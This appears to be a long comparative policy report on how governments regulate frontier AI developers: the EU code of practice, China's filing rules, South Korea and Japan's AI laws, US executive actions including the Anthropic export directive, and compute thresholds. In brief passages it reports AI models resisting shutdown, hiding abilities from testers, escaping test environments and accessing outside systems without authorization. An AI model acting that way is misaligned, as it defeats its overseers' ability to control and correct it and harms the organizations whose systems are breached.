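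Meta must still comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the code. The act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Meta must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code. Meta may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the office will know less about how the company works.

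Until August 2026 these were fairly distant threats. The AI Office spent the first year in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* noted that Meta had still not signed when those powers took effect. Meta evidently thinks not signing is worth the extra scrutiny, or expects the scrutiny to be mild.

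### When a code asks for more or less than the law

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to the code's legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The objection has some basis, since METR's comparison of the two texts attributes the safety frameworks, release reports and internal governance rules to the code and not to the act. The code also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless those models are similarly safe to existing ones, while CSIS notes that the act itself doesn't make outside evaluation compulsory.

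Signing the code is voluntary, but that only partly answers Kaplan's complaint. If the Commission asks companies that don't sign to compare their measures with the code, the code becomes the standard for everyone, including companies that think it exceeds the law. A company can still argue that its own method works just as well, though this will be easier for some measures than for others. It is hard to see how a developer could show that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks without something like a framework and a report on each model. Kaplan's complaint has more force against the measures on outside evaluators and internal governance, where a company might achieve the same goal in another way.

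A code can also require too little. The EU code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves signatories to identify any others. The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider and, according to CSIS, includes violations of rights and environmental harm. A company could therefore assess the four listed risks carefully, overlook another and fail to comply with the act. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, which protects the public if the experts who drafted it missed something but also reduces the legal certainty that makes signing attractive.

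Under the EU code, each signatory still writes its own framework, so the problem of self-written rules remains. The company must reassess its framework at least once a year, record what it has changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version. If it relaxes a safeguard to release a risky model, it may still have broken Article 55, which requires it to mitigate the risk, even if it followed its revised framework perfectly. The state laws have no equivalent duty, so a company that weakens its framework, publishes its reasons on time and follows the new version has complied with them.

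| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who decides the content | The developer, on ten required topics | The developer, on the same topics "in detail" | The developer, on the same topics | The signatory, within the code's measures |
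| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if safety requires it |
| Rule on changes | Publish the change and the reason within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Record the change and the reason, and inform the AI Office |
| Duty to reduce risk apart from the framework | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act | Article 55 of the AI Act |

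The American laws do better at making frameworks public. Anyone can read a framework published under SB 53 and compare it with what the company does, while the EU requires a public summary only where it is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Mistral signed the whole code, yet the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it in 2026, possibly because Mistral gave the AI Office a document that outsiders cannot see. The EU's protection against weak frameworks therefore depends heavily on how closely the AI Office reads them and whether it is willing to object.

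The EU may also find it difficult to make the code stricter. The AI Office will review it at least every two years and can update it sooner, but signatories must then decide whether to sign the new version, and they can withdraw from the code at any time. Some of the companies that are most important to cover could reject a stricter code. Those companies would still have to comply with Article 55, and would face the same questions about their methods that Meta does now.

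## Filing, technical standards and framework laws: China, South Korea and Japan

California, New York and the EU wrote into law practices that companies had already promised to follow. China's rules for generative AI, by contrast, took effect in August 2023, 16 months before its leading developers made a joint safety pledge. South Korea and Japan have since passed general AI laws. South Korea's law leaves much of the detail to a decree, and Japan's has no penalties.

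### From security assessment to launch in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, released draft rules for comment in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It issued the final version with six other central regulators on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) came into force on 15 August. No legislature had to vote on the measures because regulators issued them.

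The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which includes almost any popular chatbot.

A company with such a chatbot first assesses it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, passing requires the company to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individuals' rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. The company then applies through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC completes the filing. After that, the company can launch the chatbot but must display the model's name and filing number in the app or on the product page. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model registers it with the local office instead.

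By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The filings include 133 completed in September and October. These figures cover only completed filings and registrations, so they don't show how many companies failed or gave up.

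Filing in China works more like a license, because the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market by withholding a filing number. California's attorney general, by contrast, can sue a company after it breaks its own framework. Filing gives the CAC a great deal of leverage, but *Frontier Safety Policies* finds that the Chinese rules focus on harmful content and security, and much less on catastrophic risks. A chatbot could therefore pass without anyone having tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

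### How a recommended standard gains force

The Interim Measures include little about how a company should measure any of this. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, provides the detail. It published a technical document in February 2024 and developed it into a national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets unusually exact limits. A company may not train on data from a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or harmful. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of the 31 risks the standard lists.

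The "GB/T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so it is not compulsory in itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A company that ignored it would have to convince officials in some other way that its service was safe before launching it. Meta is in a similar position in the EU after refusing to sign the code of practice, but it can keep its models on the market while it makes its case.

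Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably made the requirements more practical, but it also gave them a chance to keep the requirements manageable. In a note to its English translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

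Other parts of the government are also writing tests. In July 2026, a research center under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. The center said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that companies needed a standard testing platform to help them comply.

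### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader document with no legal force. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The framework is a government guide to AI risks and how to manage them, and has little in common with the safety frameworks that companies write about their own models.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) focuses much more on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and has an appendix on managing their risks. It describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments. It also calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks but doesn't specify what those norms should be.

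In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave two reasons companies might follow a non-binding document. Regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them, and users may trust companies more if they follow it. The first reason is probably stronger, because the CAC, which guided the drafting, also decides whether a company can launch its service.

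Version 2.0 of the framework may also preview technical standards and perhaps regulations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It introduced five levels of risk, based on how and where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. TC260 has already followed this up by inviting experts to help draft a national standard for grading AI applications, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

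Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, argues that the CAC had become cautious about new binding laws and was keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates. That was a fair description in 2025, but the CAC has since issued at least one more binding rule. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the CAC and four other agencies finalized a regulation on AI companions in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The CAC's list of filings for September and October includes one humanlike interaction service.

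Regulators can also issue guidance before the tests needed to check compliance exist. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, the CAC official Wang Zhiwei says regular professional testing is urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. These gaps are significant because China has had compulsory assessments for three years.

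### Chinese companies' pledges on severe risks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments arranged by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models and services before release, and to keep testing them afterward through security assessments, red-teaming and checks on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They also promised to set up procedures for dealing with vulnerabilities and other risks.

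Companies updated the text in July 2025, and five new signatories joined. The companies now promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies* cautiously interprets this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a much more specific model for companies to adopt. Its "yellow lines" call for extra safeguards, and its "red lines" can stop further development or release. One red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

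The promise to assess models before release added little for companies that already had to file their services. The newer pledges covered continued testing and, from 2025, frontier risks. US companies promised to test for severe risks before any law addressed those risks, while China already had a law in place when its companies made their pledges, though it mostly dealt with other issues.

As of late 2026, none of the promises on severe risks appears to have become a binding duty to test for them. In June, *Frontier Safety Policies* was still recommending that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain safety frameworks. Version 3.0 of the Governance Framework, released three months later, is only guidance.

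The government has moved closer to such a duty in other ways. An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. The guidelines are more specific than the pledges, but they cover how agents behave in use and do not require a model to pass a dangerous-capability test before launch.

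China could probably introduce such a test quickly by adding severe risks to the national standard, since officials already use it for filing. The test would still not cover models that companies use only internally, because the filing requirement applies to public services. A broader AI law could cover them. AsiaOne reports that Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research into such legislation. For now, the "interim" measures of 2023 remain the central rules.

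### South Korea's framework act and decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Creation of a Foundation for Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024. The act came into force on 22 January 2026. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry, and it leaves many of the details to a presidential decree.

Article 32 contains the main duties for frontier models. A company whose model exceeds a certain level of training compute must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act leaves the compute threshold to the decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations, so the government can change it without returning to the National Assembly.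 The ministry can also give further instructions on how to carry out the duties.

This flexibility makes it harder for companies to prepare. The government was still consulting on the decree in November 2025, about two months before the act took effect. Companies had known for almost a year that they might have safety duties but could not be sure which models those duties would cover.

The act requires companies above the threshold to meet some of the Seoul commitments, including sharing results with the government. But Article 32 does not require them to publish a safety framework or to hold back a model whose risks are too high. Holding back such a model is the most demanding Seoul commitment, and California's SB 53 also leaves it voluntary.

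The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. If a company neglects Article 32, the ministry can order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a large developer, the order, which can include suspending the conduct in question, is likely to matter more than the fine.

The government also announced a grace period of at least one year before it would impose fines, during which it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The earliest date for fines is therefore 22 January 2027. The duties have applied since January 2026, so South Korea's first year under the law is evidence of whether companies comply when they have little reason to fear punishment, but not yet of whether the fines work.

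### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI. It created a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan.

Article 7 legally requires companies that develop or use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no fine or other penalty for failing to do so. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The Hiroshima code is an obvious source for them, since Japan chaired the G7 when the group agreed on it. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, advice and information based on what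 it finds.

Companies still have practical reasons to cooperate. Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, asking companies to change their behavior without ordering them to. A company that refuses may later need the same government's goodwill, for example to win a public contract. It also risks bad publicity if the government investigates a harmful case and publishes its findings. Japan's laws on personal data, copyright and crime still apply to AI and have their own penalties. If enough companies refused, the government could ask parliament for a stricter law.

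These pressures make the Japanese system quasi-binding, at least for companies with a large business in Japan. They are probably much weaker for a foreign developer with few customers or staff there. They also work better for some risks than for others. The government can use data protection law to punish a company that misuses personal information, but that law gives it little leverage over a developer that declines to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Most of the other penalties would apply only after someone had suffered harm.

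### Speed, detail and flexibility

| | China: measures and filing | China: standards and Governance Framework | South Korea: act and decree | Japan: promotion act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Four months from public draft to force | About 20 months from technical document to national standard in force; a new Framework every year | 13 months from passage to force, then at least a year without fines | About three months from passage to full force |
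| Detail | General aims and a fixed procedure | Numerical limits and test methods in the standard; broad advice in the Framework | Exact compute threshold; general duties | General duty to cooperate; detail left to guidelines |
| How the rules change | Regulators amend them | TC260 revises them | The government amends the decree | The government revises its guidelines |
| Cost of refusing | No launch | A harder route through filing | An order to correct, then a small fine | Publicity, loss of goodwill and risk under other laws |

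China acted quickly because its regulators could issue binding rules themselves. Japan had to pass a law, but it also acted quickly because the law demanded very little of companies, which therefore needed less time to prepare. South Korea took longer because it was creating enforceable duties and also had to write the decree.

China's short rule and long standard together give companies the clearest instructions. They also give officials a lot of discretion, because a company cannot easily tell how much of a recommended standard it must follow to get a filing number. South Korea's decree is better in this respect because companies can read the threshold in a binding text, which the government must change openly to cover more models.

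Many other governments have also preferred flexible rules to binding ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which covers places that host no frontier developer, found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law as of 30 July 2026. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's Article 32 comes close, because a company would struggle to assess a model's risks without testing it. But the article does not name any test, and companies would not know how much testing was enough until the ministry named one.

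## Agreements and government pressure without a statute: the US federal government, the United Kingdom and Canada

Japan's guidance to AI companies rests on a law, but the US federal government, the United Kingdom and Canada have no statute on frontier models. They have relied on older powers, on agreements with individual companies and on requests that a company might be unwise to refuse. US policy has changed the most. The federal government imposed a reporting duty in 2023, dropped it in 2025, and briefly required a license for two models in June 2026.

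### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the White House commitments. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. California and New York later adopted the same figure. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their red-teaming results.

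An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't create duties for private companies unless Congress has already given the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defense depends on. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so reporting became mandatory. Companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they did, but the red-teaming itself stayed voluntary.

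Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to secure defense supplies, not to supervise commercial software, and the courts never settled the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order that same day (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), ending the duty after less than 15 months.

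### Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A weaker arrangement remained in place after the change of president. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

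The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 but kept the agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in 2026, while the White House was working on its own plan for early access, according to CSIS. The agreements probably lasted because both sides benefit. Companies get testing by experts who can draw on classified knowledge, and the government learns about new models early.

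Outsiders benefit less because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI also has no power to stop a release because of the test results.

### The June 2026 order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered a compulsory review of such models. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review instead.

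The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may have to wait longer.

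Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers might decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

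Even so, several commentators expected the arrangement to become more binding. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out a licensing agency but builds the measuring tool such an agency would need. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout praised its voluntary design in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). He warned, however, that secret benchmarks and federal decisions could still turn into gatekeeping that favors established companies.

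Officials had 60 days to design the framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The export-control directive against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organizations. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs an export license for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to either model. The broadcaster DW reports that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

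The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the export rule had the effect of a product recall. A developer that verified its customers' identities would have faced much less disruption from the same letter.

The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis.

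HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that the letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The same section provides for several agencies to identify those technologies together. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). His reading of the law is open to dispute, but Anthropic would have had trouble challenging it in court because the act exempts decisions under it from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

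The government began to ease the controls two weeks later, when it let some trusted US organizations use Mythos again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored public access to Fable by the next day.

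### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the federal government now licenses frontier models in practice. His article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what outsiders still don't know about the unpublished framework, including which models it covers and who has access to it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, made a similar argument in June, when its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system "de facto involuntary licensing."

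Conner's best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under control. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did.

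A licensing system normally forbids anyone to act without permission. The June letter imposed such a rule, but only on foreign access to two models and only for 18 days. No rule stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6; it agreed to a request. The treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier gave it a very good reason to agree, but it may also have shared the government's concerns or wanted to protect its government contracts.

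The Center for American Progress goes too far in describing the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. Lutnick sent the letter ten days into the 60-day period for designing the framework, so the program did not yet exist and Anthropic could not have refused to join it.

"Licensing" therefore misdescribes the law, but it describes fairly accurately how Anthropic and OpenAI released their most capable models that June and July. It is harder to tell whether the term still fits while the framework remains secret. The clearest test would come if a developer released a covered model without first offering it to the government. If the developer faced no consequences, the framework would be voluntary in practice.

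In one way, American developers are worse off than under a real license, because they have no public criteria to meet and no formal route of appeal. A Chinese developer that needs a filing number can read the procedure and the standard that officials use. By late June, some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

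### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this one.

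Before the accord was signed, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The text had four commitments and no dates. Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

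| Commitment | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from accessing systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
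| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, much as the Seoul deadline did for safety frameworks. By January anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds, because the reports go to the company's own board. The accord does not commit companies to share test results with the government or report incidents to it, although incidents prompted the meeting. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, also sees a "giant loophole" in the promised audits.

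The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI but, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it is the federal agency best placed to act if a company publicly promises an audit and then fakes it.

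Like the 2023 commitments, the accord leaves room for law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord acknowledges that codifying its measures may eventually make sense, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as complete. The libertarian Cato Institute also welcomed the accord, though Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

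### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The administration has been trying to override stronger state laws, but none of the proposals would do so.

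Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest in that its revised text sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system by statute, requiring companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time in a field where Anthropic released Mythos, lost control over its launch schedule and signed the accord within six months.

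None of these proposals looks close to passing. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has described consensus as "elusive", as Duball reports. But all three proposals answer the complaint about the June directive, because each would base the power the government used against Anthropic on a law written for that purpose.

### The United Kingdom's institute and its missing bill

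The UK's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. The institute is part of a government department and has no legal right to see a model, so its access depends on what each company agrees to. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given it access to models before release.

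Access has improved since. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with the Americans later in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. The government also signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, covering the use of AI in public services and research on security. A company that hopes to sell to the British government has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the institute, but the government also has a reason not to press a supplier too hard.

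Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute independence from ministers. Ministers then postponed the bill. Press reports said this was partly to stay close to the Trump administration. More than two years after the King's Speech, the promised regulation has not become law.

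The British institute also depends on American policy, since most of the models it wants to test come from US companies. Conner raises the open question of whether the secret US framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could cut off much of the institute's access, and a British statute would help only if a US company put its British business ahead of its own government's wishes.

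### Canada's code and the bill that lapsed

Canada published its voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Signatories promise to assess foreseeable harms, test their systems against attack and, if they develop systems for public use, arrange outside audits before release. Signatories that operate the systems promise to record incidents. As written, the code is more demanding than the White House commitments.

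The signatories are mostly Canadian companies and users of AI, such as BlackBerry and Telus. Cohere, the country's best-known model developer, also signed, but the largest American developers did not. The code's fairly demanding commitments therefore cover companies whose models are mostly not at the frontier.

The government intended the code to serve until a law was in place. It had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, and later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Critics complained that the proposed act left too much to later regulations, including the definition of the "high-impact" systems it would cover. Bill C-27 was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and caused the bill to lapse.

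Mark Carney's government has not simply revived the bill. Evan Solomon, whom Carney made Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, promised a lighter approach with more emphasis on adoption and economic growth. Canada also has an AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 and does research but does not regulate. The voluntary code was supposed to fill a gap of a year or two before the law took effect, but the bill lapsed and the code is still in place.

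### Speed, arbitrariness and reversal

The best argument for acting without a statute is speed. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53. If the flaw in Fable's safeguards had been as serious as officials feared, acting that quickly might have mattered a great deal. Legislation can be slow and still fail, as in Canada, where Parliament worked on a bill for two and a half years without passing it.

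The government could lift the controls quickly when its view of the risk changed, but outsiders could not tell whether the risk had changed or only the politics. This weakens the argument that flexibility is an advantage. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Even before the directive, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticized the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The Center for American Progress accepts that the directive may have been legitimate but objects to the process, and that position seems right.

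Anthropic takes a similar position, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A law could keep most of the speed by letting officials act first, provided that they gave written reasons and a court could review the order within days. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review.

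Informal arrangements are also easy to undo, some more than others. Biden's reporting duty ended in a day even though it was backed by penalties. The testing agreements survived without penalties because no president had a reason to end them. They would be much less secure if the tests began to delay profitable releases, because a company could then withdraw and CAISI could not make it stay. Undoing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature or a successful challenge from outside the state, and the developers it covers would have to keep complying in the meantime.

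## Deciding which developers and models are covered

California's SB 53 binds very few companies. Any law on frontier AI has to separate the companies it covers from everyone else who builds or adapts models. Lawmakers have used four tests: how much computing went into a model, how much revenue its developer has, whether officials have designated the model, and whether the developer offers a service to the public.

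### The tests in force

The EU combines a compute threshold with official designation and does not consider the developer's revenue. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer can contest this by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. As METR notes, the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or cover one below it. An annex lists what officials should consider when they designate a model, including its size, benchmark results and number of users.

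California uses both compute and revenue to decide which developers are covered. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois use the same tests, according to METR.

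SB 53's revenue test was a late addition. In July 2025, the California State Assembly proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it in response to the bill's opponents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

South Korea also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but has no revenue test. China's rules for generative AI cover only services offered to the public, regardless of computing power or revenue. A startup with a modest public chatbot may therefore have to file it with regulators, while a company that uses a much more powerful model only internally does not.

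### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The American figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set 10^26 operations as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined which models companies had to report. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at roughly a fifth of that, so the figure was aimed at the next generation. The order was revoked before the department replaced the figure, but California had already used it in SB 1047 and later used it again in SB 53. Three state laws now include the figure.

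EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations about six weeks after Biden signed the order. They wanted to cover the most advanced models already available, and the European Commission said at the time that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither the EU's figure nor the order's was based on evidence that models become dangerous at that level of computing power.

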